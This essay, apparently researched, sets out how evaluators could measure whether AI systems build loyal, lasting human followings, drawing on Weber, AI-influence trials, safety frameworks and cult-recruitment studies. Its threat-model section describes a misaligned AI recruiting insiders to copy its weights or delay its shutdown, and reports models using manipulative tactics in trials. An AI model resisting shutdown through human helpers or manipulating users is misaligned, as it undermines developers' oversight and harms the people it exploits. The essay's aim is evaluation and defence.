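# Measuring whether AI systems can cultivate devoted and lasting human followings

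## What it means for an AI system to have a following

An AI system has a following when a set of people are loyal to it or to its cause, have ties to one another, and act on its requests over time. Sociologists have long studied how prophets, generals and party leaders gain followings. Research on AI systems has mostly addressed the narrower question of how a conversation affects one person.

An AI system can change someone's opinion without gaining a follower. Suppose a voter talks with a chatbot about a housing policy for ten minutes, moves from 40 to 52 on a 100-point scale of support, and never thinks about the chatbot again. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has recorded shifts of about that size. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the Institute's work, Anna Gausen gives 12 to 16 percentage points for the strongest models in a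 study of 77,000 people. Now suppose a chatbot's users run a forum about it, bring in their friends, and spend months defending it against critics and against the company that plans to switch it off. Parts of this have already happened, in the campaign by users to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o model and in spiralism, a loose online movement around mystical writing that people produce with chatbots. A before-and-after opinion scale is enough to measure the change in the voter, but it would miss almost everything the forum's users do.

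### Four properties

Loyalty means people stick with the system or its cause even when something else would serve them better or demand less of them. Community means they know and deal with one another, not only the system. Obedience means they do what the system asks because it asked. Persistence is how much of the loyalty and activity remains after a stated time, especially once the organizer (whoever gathered the group, here an AI system) is gone.

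Obedience needs the most care because it is easy to confuse with persuasion. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) took it to mean that people treat the command itself as the reason to act, whatever they think of its merits. Someone who gives $50 to a flood charity because a chatbot told them to is obeying, while someone who gives the same amount after the chatbot has laid out the charity's record is acting on an argument. The donation looks the same in both cases, so testers need to include some requests without arguments to tell them apart.

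Each property can occur without the others. *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI — and millions are listening* (Anis, 2026) reports on AI-generated preachers with very large audiences. A listener may come back every morning for a year without knowing another listener or doing anything in response. A band's fan club has loyalty and community, often for decades, but the singer does not give the members orders, and most would not take such orders seriously.

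A lonely user may have an attachment to a chatbot, meaning one person's emotional bond with it, and keep it up for years without meeting another user or taking any of the chatbot's advice. The pool from which such users come is large. The religion scholar Morgan Shipley (2026), in *The Guru in Your Pocket*, cites a Pew survey in which about 1 in 10 American adults, and 1 in 5 of those under 30, reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. (That is a count of use. How many of them are attached is a separate matter.)

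An AI agent with a budget could hire fifty freelancers who would do as it asked, and perhaps get to know each other in a shared chat channel, but they would stop when the money stopped. Weber thought that purely material interests make for a relatively unstable bond between a chief and the chief's staff. An evaluator who counts completed tasks without checking who paid for them will mistake paid workers for followers.

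A following is most likely to start from one of these near misses. A fan club would have all four properties if its members began to take instructions, and scattered users who are attached to a system might have them too if they found one another and a common cause. It therefore makes sense to measure each property separately and by degree. Weber defined authority in terms of degree, as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. An evaluator can estimate that probability by making a request and counting how many people comply.

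### Charismatic authority, and what changes with software

Weber's charismatic authority rests on devotion to one person's exceptional sanctity, heroism or character, whereas legal authority rests on rules and offices and traditional authority on long custom. Whether a leader has charismatic authority depends on how the followers regard the leader. Weber counted Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as a probable case while allowing that Smith may have been a deliberate swindler. By the same reasoning, an evaluator can leave open whether a language model understands anything it writes. The disciples of a charismatic leader answer a call rather than pursue a career, receive no salary, and live largely on gifts. A leader who goes a long time without success, and above all without doing the followers any good, will probably lose this authority.

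Several scholars have applied Weber's idea of charismatic authority to chatbots. A religious leader gathers people who recognize the leader's authority together, whereas Shipley describes a chatbot as becoming charismatic to one person at a time, by answering each user directly, adapting to their circumstances and recalling what they asked before. Shipley also notes that AI has no congregation or membership. In *Charismatic machines*, Barisione (2026) attributes the authority to people misperceiving the system as both humanlike and superhuman, and considers it unstable because people also blame the system when they suspect manipulation or bias. This work is theory and commentary and does not measure anyone's obedience, but it suggests how a chatbot leader would differ from Weber's prophets.

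A preacher's followers hear the same sermon and see one another in the pews, so they form a community with little extra effort from the preacher. An AI system's users talk to it in private, so they form a community only if the system introduces them to each other or they find each other without its help. A chatbot that ten thousand isolated people obey would have authority in Weber's sense, which does not require an organized group, but it would not have a following as defined here.

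Privacy also weakens the check that Weber thought charisma was subject to. When a chatbot's promise to one user fails, other users don't find out, as they would if a public prophecy failed, unless they compare transcripts. Even then, the system may have given each of them a different account of the cause.

Weber observed that directing a large number of people normally requires a staff. Software that holds a million conversations at once might not need one, which would leave fewer people in a position to object or defect. But a company can alter or retire a model in an afternoon. Evaluators can then measure what people feel and do after a clean removal, which is almost never possible with a human leader.

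### How the AI Security Institute divides influence

By Gausen's definition, an AI system influences people when it convinces them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not. The Institute divides this ability into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. Deception is deliberately and strategically misinforming a user. Persuasion is directly convincing a user to adopt a belief or take an action. Relationship-seeking is behavior that invites a user to treat the system as a social partner, for instance by mirroring the user's emotions. The three often work in combination. A system may lie to persuade someone, or use months of rapport to make an argument more convincing.

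All of this happens between one system and one person. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* includes the manipulation of large groups, and the social instability that could follow, among the reasons for the work, but the main method it lists is laboratory study of effects on individuals. Leading a group also takes a skill that the division does not name, something like organizing, which involves tasks such as putting users in touch, assigning roles and settling quarrels. A model could score high on deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking but still be very bad at organizing people.

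Gausen also sorts the available tests into five kinds, from the cheapest to the most demanding:

- Refusal benchmarks put a fixed set of requests to a model and record how often it complies. Such a benchmark could include requests to help run a personality cult, though a high rate of compliance would not tell anyone whether the help was any good.
- Simulated conversations pair the model with a simulated user, a second language model that plays the human side, over many turns. Testers can see at what point attempts at influence begin.
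- In expert red teaming, specialists try by adversarial means to draw out behavior that routine tests miss.
- Usage monitoring means analyzing the chat logs of a released system, and it is the one approach here that follows people who are using the system for their own purposes.
- Randomized trials put real participants in conversation with AI systems under controlled conditions and measure what changes in the participants.

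Refusal benchmarks and simulated conversations are the most common evaluations, Gausen says, because teams can run them regularly. But they mostly record the model's output, and influence depends as much on who the user is, how long the exposure lasts and where the system is used. There is some direct evidence that simulated conversations can be misleading. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the model used manipulative tactics more often in synthetic dialogues generated by Google DeepMind researchers than it did with real participants. Gausen's team treats randomized trials as the gold standard for measuring effects on people.

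### Capability and propensity

A system's capability is the following it can build when instructed to, and its propensity is how often it tries to build one without being told. A model might be able to lead a movement but never attempt it, or it might flatter and cling to every user yet gain no followers. Capability matters most when someone with bad intentions is instructing the system, and propensity matters most when nobody has told it to seek a following.

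A single model's capability can also vary. In its account of the persuasion study published in *Science* in December 2025, the AI Security Institute reports that prompting and post-training (further training that shapes how a finished model behaves) increased persuasiveness more than model size or personalization did. Gausen adds that post-training made small, openly available models as persuasive as frontier models. So testing a model as its developer released it probably gives a lower bound on what a determined user could get it to do.

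Akbulut and colleagues measured something close to both quantities in Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When they instructed the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies in conversations about public policy contained at least one. When they gave it a hidden goal and warned it not to deceive, without telling it to use such tactics, 8.8% did. The lower figure only approximates propensity as defined above, because the model had still been assigned to persuade someone, unlike a chatbot in ordinary use.

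On public policy, both versions of the model changed participants' beliefs more than the comparison material did. The two versions did not differ significantly in this effect, although one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other. An evaluator therefore cannot learn whether manipulative tactics work just by counting them.

### Randomized trials and odds ratios

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance. Akbulut and colleagues did this with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third talked with a model that had explicit instructions to manipulate, a third talked with the same model given only a hidden goal, and a third got information cards and no AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so if the groups later differ by more than luck can explain, the treatment must have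 caused the difference.

People who spend months with a companion chatbot may well have been lonelier than non-users, or had less to do in the evenings, before they started. A survey that compares the two groups therefore cannot separate the chatbot's effects from the reasons people began using it.

Trials of this sort often report results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the share of people who do it divided by the share who do not, and the odds ratio compares the odds in two groups:

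odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is the share in the treated group and p₀ the share in the control group. Suppose that 20 of 100 people in the control group sign a petition, and 40 of 100 who talked with an AI system. The odds are 0.25 and about 0.67, and the ratio is about 2.7. A ratio of 1.0 means no difference, and anything below 1.0 means that the event was less likely after the AI conversation.

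In this example, an odds ratio of 2.7 means that twice as many people signed, not 2.7 times as many. The ratio also doesn't show how common the event is, since a rise from 10 in 1,000 to 27 in 1,000 gives roughly the same figure. Joining a group and staying in it is presumably rare, so the raw counts matter at least as much as the ratio. "No difference" means only that the model did no better or worse than whatever it was compared with. The cards that Akbulut and colleagues used also argued for one side, so a ratio of 1.0 meant that the model did no better than one-sided cards. On health questions, the model with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening views that people already leaned toward.

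### Which parts of a following the tests cover

As of December 2026, nobody has published a test in which an AI system tries to gather a group and researchers then count how many people stay, recruit others and act. Existing work covers the four properties very unevenly.

Trials that measure attachment come closest to measuring loyalty. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists controlled studies lasting from three to twelve weeks, with outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and psychological dependence. Gausen reports that the Institute's researchers found attachment and distress at separation in a month-long trial with 3,500 people. Loyalty probably develops from such feelings, though a person can miss a chatbot badly and still do nothing for it.

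The evidence on obedience comes from small actions at the end of a single session. Akbulut and colleagues invited participants to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus of about $3. On public policy, the AI conversations made people more willing to sign but had no significant effect on donations, so signatures are not a reliable stand-in for actions that require a follower to sacrifice money, time, reputation or relationships. In the finance experiments, people did become more willing to stake a small bonus. But the petition always matched the participant's own final opinion, and the experimenters made the request, so participants were acting on a belief, and the study did not test whether they would act because the model told them to.

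There is even less evidence on whether followings last. Mitchell and colleagues point out that research on manipulative chatbots has concentrated on what is visible within one session. Influence that a system spreads over many sessions is harder to detect. In longer trials, participants drop out, and those who remain may behave differently because they know researchers are logging their conversations. Paying participants creates a further problem specific to studying followings. Weber held that followers give their recognition freely, and people who return each week because a research team pays them may not be doing that.

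Neither standard trials nor usage monitoring captures the community among users. Standard trials assign individuals and keep them apart because contact between participants would confound the comparison. A trial of a following would have to randomly assign whole groups and let their members talk to each other. Usage monitoring avoids the problem of participants being paid to attend, but a developer's logs contain only conversations with the model, and the forum where users meet, recruit and argue is usually hosted by someone else.

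## Deciding which threat to test

A test has to start from a particular harm, because different harms require followings of very different kinds and sizes. One engineer who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at its request could do more damage than ten thousand people who post poems about it, but a trial designed to detect large followings would miss that engineer.

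### A movement that someone builds on purpose

A person or a state picks a cause and uses AI systems to recruit for it. The systems meet people online, keep talking in private to those who respond, and put them in touch with one another. They ask for small things at first and then for more, until the person or state running them has a group to direct at an election, a minority or a rival. Most of the victims are outside the group, though members may also lose money and friends.

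Community matters most for this threat because a movement can grow without further spending when its members bring in friends and hold each other to the cause. A state can already buy advertising and pay protesters, but it has to keep paying. Pressuring an election probably takes thousands of members, harassing one journalist perhaps fifty, and violence even fewer. The threat would look much weaker if AI organizers, told to do their best, recruited and kept no more people per dollar than human organizers using ordinary software.

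Faking a movement is easier than building one. One operator can run a coordinated network of thousands of AI personas, each with its own name and history, that argue and agree with one another until they pass for a crowd. Even with no human followers, the network can mislead a politician who mistakes it for public opinion. It can also attract real followers, because some people join whatever looks popular. Testers should therefore count only members they have confirmed are human.

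### A company that cultivates loyalty

A company wants users to come back, so it trains its chatbot to do whatever keeps them. Some users grow attached, and some of those begin to show authority projection, treating the system as a superior whose judgment outranks their own. The company can then have the chatbot recommend products or ask users to oppose a bill.

The early steps require no bad intentions. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) points out that companies have strong financial incentives to keep making chatbots more appealing. The philosopher Neil McArthur worries about the later steps. In *AI Worship as a New Form of Religion* (2023), he imagines companies using believers as customers, lobbyists and voters, or directing them to attack critics.

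Users lose first, through their spending and their personal data, and the public loses as well if the company escapes regulation. Loyalty is the property to measure, since it keeps users from leaving when the terms get worse. Revenue takes millions of mildly loyal users, but a few thousand letters may be enough to worry a legislator. It would count against the threat if users left for a better or cheaper rival about as readily as they change streaming services, and ignored requests that helped only the company. (Ordinary brands have loyal customers too, so the comparison is essential.)

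### A misaligned system with human helpers

A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. If they are about to retrain it or shut it down, it might find people who sympathize with it, win their trust, and ask them to do what it cannot do alone, such as copying its weights or delaying the shutdown. Adele Lopez has offered a similar interpretation of spiralism as an AI takeover attempt. If developers can no longer correct a powerful system, it could harm almost anyone.

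A system may need only one obedient insider. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing the company's LaMDA model, became convinced in 2022 that it was conscious, and Google fired him. His case suggests that technical knowledge and daily access don't make a person immune to such beliefs, though it does not show a system recruiting helpers. Companies can raise the number of helpers needed by requiring approval from several people, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists among the protections for unreleased weights.

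Averages are misleading for this threat. If each insider complies with probability c, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n insiders complies is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. With c at 1% and 200 insiders, that is 87%. But some insiders will report the system when it approaches them. If each does so with probability r, and the first report ends the attempt, the chance that the system finds a helper before it is reported is about c / (c + r). With r at 20%, the chance falls from 87% to about 5%.

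An evaluator therefore has to measure reporting as carefully as compliance. A small trial can't rule the threat out, because even if none of 300 participants complies, the true rate could be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Better evidence against the threat would be a high rate of reporting among people who hold real access, or a system that never looks for helpers when it has a reason and an opportunity to.

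The threat can also come from a crowd, with thousands of users campaigning against a shutdown. Persistence matters most in that case, because a company can wait out supporters who lose interest within a month.

### A following that nobody intended

A chatbot trained to be agreeable goes along with a user's idea that it is a higher being. The user posts the conversation, and people who have had similar conversations reply. They collect the outputs into something like a scripture, and a few begin to find instructions in it. McArthur warns that followers may do something dangerous because they interpret a statement as a call to do it.

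RAND researchers have analyzed 43 cases of "AI psychosis", in which conversations with AI reinforced delusions, including a belief that the user was in contact with the universe or a higher power. These are individual cases, and nobody can calculate a rate from them. Such people would become a following only if they found one another, so community is again the property to watch. A dozen members could do serious harm to themselves and their families. The threat would be smaller if most groups broke up within weeks, or if members' finances, work and relationships were no worse than those of similar people outside the groups.

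Someone may later make deliberate use of a following that no one intended to create. The RAND researchers caution that attackers could exploit such beliefs, for instance by tampering with a model's training data. A company that notices devoted users may also start asking them for things.

### One threat as a testable claim

"AI could build a movement" is too vague to test, because no result would contradict it. A trial could refute a narrower version. Take 60 groups of 25 adults in British towns who have signed up for neighborhood volunteering. Assign each group at random to an AI organizer, an experienced human organizer, or a shared chat channel with no organizer. After twelve weeks, compare the average unpaid hours per member, H. The claim is that the AI organizer achieves at least a quarter of the human organizer's gain:

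(H_AI − H_none) ÷ (H_human − H_none) ≥ 0.25

If members average 4 hours with no organizer, 12 with a human and 7 with the AI system, the ratio is 3/8 and the claim passes the test. If the AI groups average only 5 hours, the ratio is 1/8 and the claim fails. A second threshold, for persistence, could require the AI groups to keep at least half of their gain four weeks after the researchers remove the AI organizer.

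These numbers are illustrative, and a team would have to fix its own before the trial starts. A quarter is a high enough bar because a human organizer can look after only a few groups, while software can run thousands, so even a mediocre AI organizer could gather more people for the same money. Because members of a group influence one another, the trial has 60 independent units, 20 per condition, rather than 1,500.

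Success would show that an AI system can organize people who already want to help. It would not show whether they would follow the system into something harmful. A failure at twelve weeks would not rule out slower growth over a year.

### What current rules cover

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) includes a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A critical capability level is a point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches this one if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" among the people who interact with it, in situations the company has identified as high-stakes, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls the level exploratory.

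The definition has no time limit, so a slow effect could meet it. It is less clear whether a group-level effect could, because the wording concerns interactions with the model, and someone whose friend brought them into a movement may never have interacted with it. The company also classifies manipulation as misuse by threat actors, which fits a state building a movement but not a following that nobody intended. It has a separate level for misalignment, based on stealth and situational awareness, but a system with enough human helpers might not need much stealth.

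Slowness lowers the priority of the risk. Google DeepMind cites the lower speed of such harms and society's ability to defend itself as reasons against costlier security for the model's weights. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the level alongside manipulation experiments, which measured effects within single sessions.

The Code of Practice gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers who sign must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes as including harm to societal well-being and democratic processes. A slow, group-level effect could fall under either requirement. But developers write their own risk scenarios, and one who never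 thinks of a devoted following has no specific duty to test for it. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) also defines harmful manipulation as a strategic distortion of behavior or beliefs, which fits poorly with a following that forms without anyone planning it.

Article 5 of the AI Act is binding and comes closest to covering such an effect. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort the behavior of a person or group, where this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion doesn't have to be intended, and harms that accumulate over time count, according to the Act's preamble. But a regulator would have to prove each element, and a chatbot that wins devotion through months of open friendliness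 may not have used any of the banned techniques. The article also bans exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it isn't obvious that loneliness qualifies.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI closely tracks a capability under the framework only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet the criteria and said it would handle the risk through usage policies and investigations of misuse.

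A following that builds slowly would almost certainly fail the same criteria. Its harms are not immediate, so someone would have to show that they could not be remedied, and nobody can yet measure the capability. Persuasion is also missing from OpenAI's second list, the research categories, which covers risks that need better measurement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this omission in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. The research categories do include a model's ability to resist shutdown and acquire resources, so OpenAI might still review a system with human helpers under those categories.

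Manipulation returned in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with EU and Californian law. The company defines the risk there but sets no tiers for it, and prefers to monitor for it after release rather than test for it beforehand. That is reasonable for a threat that takes months to develop, provided that the monitoring covers more than chat logs. However, the document's numerical example of systemic risk is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from "a single incident", and a following that ruined its members one at a time might never cause one.

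In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to an unreleased model's break-in at Hugging Face and to the hacking ability of another model, Astra. Neither reason concerns persuasion. OpenAI had not published a new version by early December.

### Whether the worry is overstated

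Prophets and revolutionaries often win devotion through sacrifice. They go to prison or give away what they own, and followers take this as proof of sincerity. McArthur lists freedom from pain, hunger and desire among the traits that make AI seem divine, but that freedom also leaves a chatbot with nothing to give up. A chatbot also can't share a meal with its followers or sit with them in hospital. Most people who try a new app or group lose interest in it anyway. McArthur also expects constant disputes among believers because different chatbots will produce different doctrines, and these disputes would make it hard for believers to act together.

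McArthur replies that human members can supply what the software lacks. The first person to quit a job for the cause, or to host a meeting, sets the example of sacrifice on the system's behalf. McArthur compares this to QAnon, an American conspiracy movement that spread through message boards and private chats. It formed around Donald Trump, who did not openly lead it, and it still had dangerous effects offline. On the objection that people would lose interest, McArthur calculates that if 0.05% of a billion users came to worship an AI system, they would number 500,000, about as many followers as Scientology has.

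The reply is weaker than it sounds. McArthur chose the 0.05% as an illustration, and worshippers are not necessarily obedient. People also wrote and spread QAnon's material, so its growth is weak evidence of what software could do. The skeptics are probably right that a mass movement would be hard to build without human organizers. Their argument is much weaker against the insider threat, which needs no congregation and may need only one act. A trial could also test their argument's prediction that AI-run groups that meet in person will outlast those that meet only online.

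### McArthur's case for tolerating AI worship

McArthur accepts that the dangers of AI-based religion are real but argues that the potential for harm alone doesn't justify suppressing it. McArthur thinks suppression would fail because users get around restrictions and companies can move to more permissive countries. It could also backfire by driving believers underground and strengthening the extremists among them. McArthur expects most AI worshippers, like most religious people, to be peaceful and to find comfort and company in their faith, and sees no basis for giving that faith less legal protection than older ones. In a shorter version for The Conversation, McArthur supports rules against companies exploiting believers and against chatbots telling them to commit violence, but opposes making companies restrict their chatbots to stop such religions from emerging.

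The prediction that most worshippers would be peaceful rests on an analogy with existing religions. The analogy is incomplete because, as McArthur's own list of risks shows, a private company would own the object of worship and could rewrite it overnight. The RAND commentary makes the related point that clergy, texts and long-established communities have traditionally mediated between believers and whatever they trust.

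Even so, McArthur's argument should affect how evaluators score a test. They should record what members do to other people, what members give up and who gains from it, and whether members can leave. If evaluators counted devotion itself as harm, they would flag a peaceful prayer group and pass a secular fan club that harasses critics on a chatbot's instructions.

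## How many people join cults, and how many stay

A trial can compare an AI organizer with a human one, but testers also need to know what human organizers normally achieve. The best figures come from research on what most people call cults, which are small, unfamiliar religious groups that ask a great deal of their members.

Scholars often avoid the word. According to Psychiatric Times' *Clinical Update on Cults* (1996), it historically meant an innovative religious system, as opposed to a sect, which had broken away from an established religion. In everyday speech it now means something closer to "dangerous group", so a researcher who uses it has half answered the question before collecting any data. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, calls it pejorative and writes "new religious movement" instead. The neutral term has its own cost, since it puts a harmless meditation circle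 in the same class as a group that ruins its members. (Psychologists have tried to tell the two apart with questionnaires about abuse within groups.)

### From a first visit to full membership

The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the British branch of the Unification Church, whose members the newspapers called Moonies. During 1979 Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had signed up for its live-in workshops in or near London, which the press and many parents believed brainwashed people. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, recalls that 90% of those who attended did not join, and that most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years. The full results are in Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). A review in The Spectator (1984) reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

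Many more people dropped out before the workshop. Wikipedia's *The Making of a Moonie* quotes a summary in which fewer than 1 in 200 visitors to a Moonie center were still in the movement two years on. If every lasting member came through a workshop, 40 of them imply at least 8,000 visitors:

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a center | 8,000 or more | |
| Attend a workshop | 1,000 | 12.5% or less |
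| Join for more than a week | 100 | 10% |
| Full-time members two years later | 40 | 40% |

According to the same summary, 5% of workshop guests were still full-time after one year. If the two accounts are comparable, about half of the joiners left in the first year and only a fifth of the rest left in the second.

In *Psychological Induction into the Large Group* (1980), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 guests through a series of Unification Church workshops in the United States. After the first two days, 30 went on to a seven-day workshop. 18 of them continued to a 21-day workshop, and 9 finally joined. Just under 9% of the original guests therefore joined, close to Barker's 10%. Most of those who dropped out did so after the first weekend.

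Both studies cover one movement in one period, and both start with people who were curious enough to give up a weekend. An evaluator who reports "4% retention" for an AI organizer therefore has to specify the starting group, because the same 40 people are 40% of the joiners, 4% of the workshop guests and at most 0.5% of the visitors.

The figures also show how hard it is for such a movement to grow. The recruitment ratio is the average number of new members whom one member brings in over the whole of that member's stay. Write a for the number of people a member brings to a workshop each year, j for the share of them who join, and L for the average stay in years. Then

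recruitment ratio = a × j × L

and the movement shrinks if the ratio is below 1. Barker's figures give j = 0.10. L is probably between two and three years, depending on how quickly the veterans leave. With L at 2.5, each member has to bring four people a year to a workshop just to keep the movement the same size.

A movement that gains 100 members a year and keeps them for 2.5 years on average levels off at about 250. The real numbers for the Moonies in Britain were similar. British Religion in Numbers lists 224 British members in Barker's surveys of 1978–79, and Barker said on the radio that there were fewer than 150 in the country. Listeners were indignant, because many people believed there were tens of thousands. One caller, who chaired a group opposed to the movement, knew of hundreds who had joined. Barker replied that hundreds could have joined and left again, and that visibility is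 a poor guide to size. Students in Helsinki once told Barker that Finland had no Moonies, half an hour after Barker had had coffee with five of them. Students in British Columbia were sure there were hundreds nearby, but Barker could find only four. An estimate of an AI system's following based on how much people talk about it could be too high or too low.

### Why people join

Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, studied the Unification Church (under an invented name) when it had only 21 American converts. They proposed seven conditions, each of them necessary and all of them together sufficient:

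1. The person feels acute and lasting tension between life as it is and life as they want it.
2. They look for religious solutions to problems, rather than political or psychiatric ones.
3. They think of themselves as a religious seeker.
4. They meet the group at a turning point, such as a divorce or the loss of a job.
5. They form an emotional bond with one or more members.
6. They have few ties outside the group, or the ties they have don't hold them back.
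7. They spend a great deal of time with members.

Someone who meets only the first six of the seven conditions for conversion may become a "verbal convert", who professes the belief but does nothing for it. Lofland and Stark found that people became "total converts", who gave the group their time and money, only after intensive contact with members began. An evaluator can use this distinction to separate people who say they believe in an AI system's cause from people who will make sacrifices for it.

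Lofland and Stark had full information on all seven conditions for only 15 people, and all 15 were converts. Many people are unhappy, religious and recently divorced, and the study provides no way to estimate what share of them would join. Breschel notes in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* that Lofland later described the model as an example of how to build a model for a particular movement, not as a general theory.

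Others applied the model more widely anyway. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested it on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose American members lived in their own homes and chanted daily. Snow spent a year and a half in the movement as a participant observer, and the two researchers coded 504 testimonies from its newspaper. Converts reported about three problems each from their earlier lives, but surveys of ordinary Americans found similar worries. Several converts said they had not known they were miserable until they joined. One recalled feeling "pretty cool" at the time and only later seeing themselves as a total loser. Conversion had changed how they remembered their past, so an interview with a convert is weak evidence about their life before joining.

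Fewer than a quarter of the converts had been religious seekers. Only the emotional bond with members and the intensive contact held up as conditions for conversion, and Snow and Phillips thought conversion to any movement was very unlikely without them. Of the 330 testimonies with usable information, 270 (82%) came from people brought in by a friend or relative.

*Social Networks and Social Movements* (Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson, 1980) extends the same argument to movements in general, arguing that who joins depends less on what people want than on whom they know. Most recruits in the movements it compares joined through people they already knew. The exception was Hare Krishna, whose members lived apart from society and recruited mainly strangers in public places. *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) reports that scholars of protest now widely accept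 the importance of personal networks, but adds that organizations and the mass media mobilize people too.

This seems to clash with the idea that converts are loners. *Patterns of Movement Recruitment* traces the disagreement to two fields. Scholars of politics stress dense networks, while sociologists of religion stress the lack of them. Both views can be right if friends inside the movement draw a person in and a spouse or employer outside it holds the person back. One of Lofland and Stark's earliest clusters of converts fits this explanation. Several of them were neighbors in a hamlet of half a dozen houses, and some had unhappy marriages.

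### The dispute over brainwashing

In the 1970s, parents heard that cults had techniques no young person could resist or recover from. Some paid "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of dollars to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up the faith. The belief in these techniques came from studies of prisoners in communist China and the Korean War, and its supporters argued that affection and guilt could replace physical force. In one poll that Richardson cites, 43% of 1,000 New Yorkers agreed that moving someone from organized religion to a cult required brainwashing.

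Richardson objects that the early studies were small (one had 40 subjects, another 15) and found that the techniques mostly produced outward compliance, even in captivity. A stronger argument is that a technique that turned people into robots would have produced much larger groups. About 57,000 people joined The Family, formerly the Children of God, over 25 years, but it had only about 3,000 adult members when Richardson wrote. The American Unification Church probably never had more than 10,000 members.

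The dropout figures refute the claim that recruitment was irresistible, but defenders of the movements sometimes wrongly take them to show that it was ineffective. Neither Barker nor Galanter had a control group of similar people who missed the workshop. Perhaps only one such person in 10,000 would have moved into a religious commune that month anyway. If so, a workshop that persuaded one in ten had an enormous effect. Critics of the movement made much the same point by comparing it with the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, where about 1% of the audience came forward and then went home to their ordinary jobs.

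An anthropologist's visit suggests that such an effect might consist of subtle and powerful socialization. *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (Galanti, 1984) describes a three-day workshop in California that Galanti attended under an assumed identity, expecting to find brainwashing. Galanti did not find it but was struck by how much the members' socialization had affected a visitor who was on guard against it.

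Some sociologists now use brainwashing to explain why members stay rather than why they join. Benjamin Zablocki's *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) argues that brainwashing makes it harder to leave. This would matter most for the minority who stay for years, and high dropout among newcomers is little evidence about them. Testing the idea would require evidence that long-term members want to leave and find that they can't, but people who left tend to describe their time in the group in the terms used by whoever helped them leave. Richardson cites several studies in which deprogrammed members had learned to say that they had been brainwashed. By contrast, Barker heard four former members tell a meeting of relatives that they had liked the ideas and the people, and later grew disillusioned or wanted to move on. Some of the audience shouted that they did not want to hear it.

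Evaluators of an AI organizer need to measure separately how many more people join than would have joined without it, and how much a committed member would lose by leaving. The brainwashing debate conflated these two numbers.

### Why some groups last

*Commitment and Community* (1972), by the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, compares 9 American utopian communities that lasted at least 25 years with 21 that did not, all founded before the Civil War. The lasting ones made more use of six commitment mechanisms. Members gave something up, such as alcohol or sex (sacrifice), and handed over property that they would lose by leaving (investment). They cut ties with outsiders and sometimes played down couples and families (renunciation), while shared work, meals and rituals bound them to the group (communion). Confession and public criticism weakened their sense of a private self (mortification),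 and a doctrine or leader gave them something greater to submit to (transcendence).

The direction of cause is uncertain, because a community that survives for 25 years also has 25 years in which to collect rituals.

*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested a related idea, costly signaling. Every commune has to stop members from living off other people's work. A person who doesn't believe in the cause is unlikely to fast, give up coffee and attend long services for it, so demanding rules help members recognize whom they can trust. The study compared the rules and ritual requirements of 83 American communes of the 19th century, 30 of them religious and 53 secular. The religious communes imposed more than twice as many of these requirements. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but the number of requirements made no difference to the survival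 of secular communes.

So sacrifice alone doesn't hold a group together. People may accept a ban on meat for decades if they think God ordered it, but try to negotiate if a committee did.

Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, followed 454 American communes from 1995 and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they took other factors into account. The factors that mattered were how many people lived in the commune, whether it owned its land and how long it had already existed. They argue that earlier results linking religion to survival often came from comparing those two alone. But a commune's age partly reflects its past survival, so if religion helped some communes last, holding age constant would hide part of its effect. The study is therefore stronger evidence that land and size matter than that religion doesn't.

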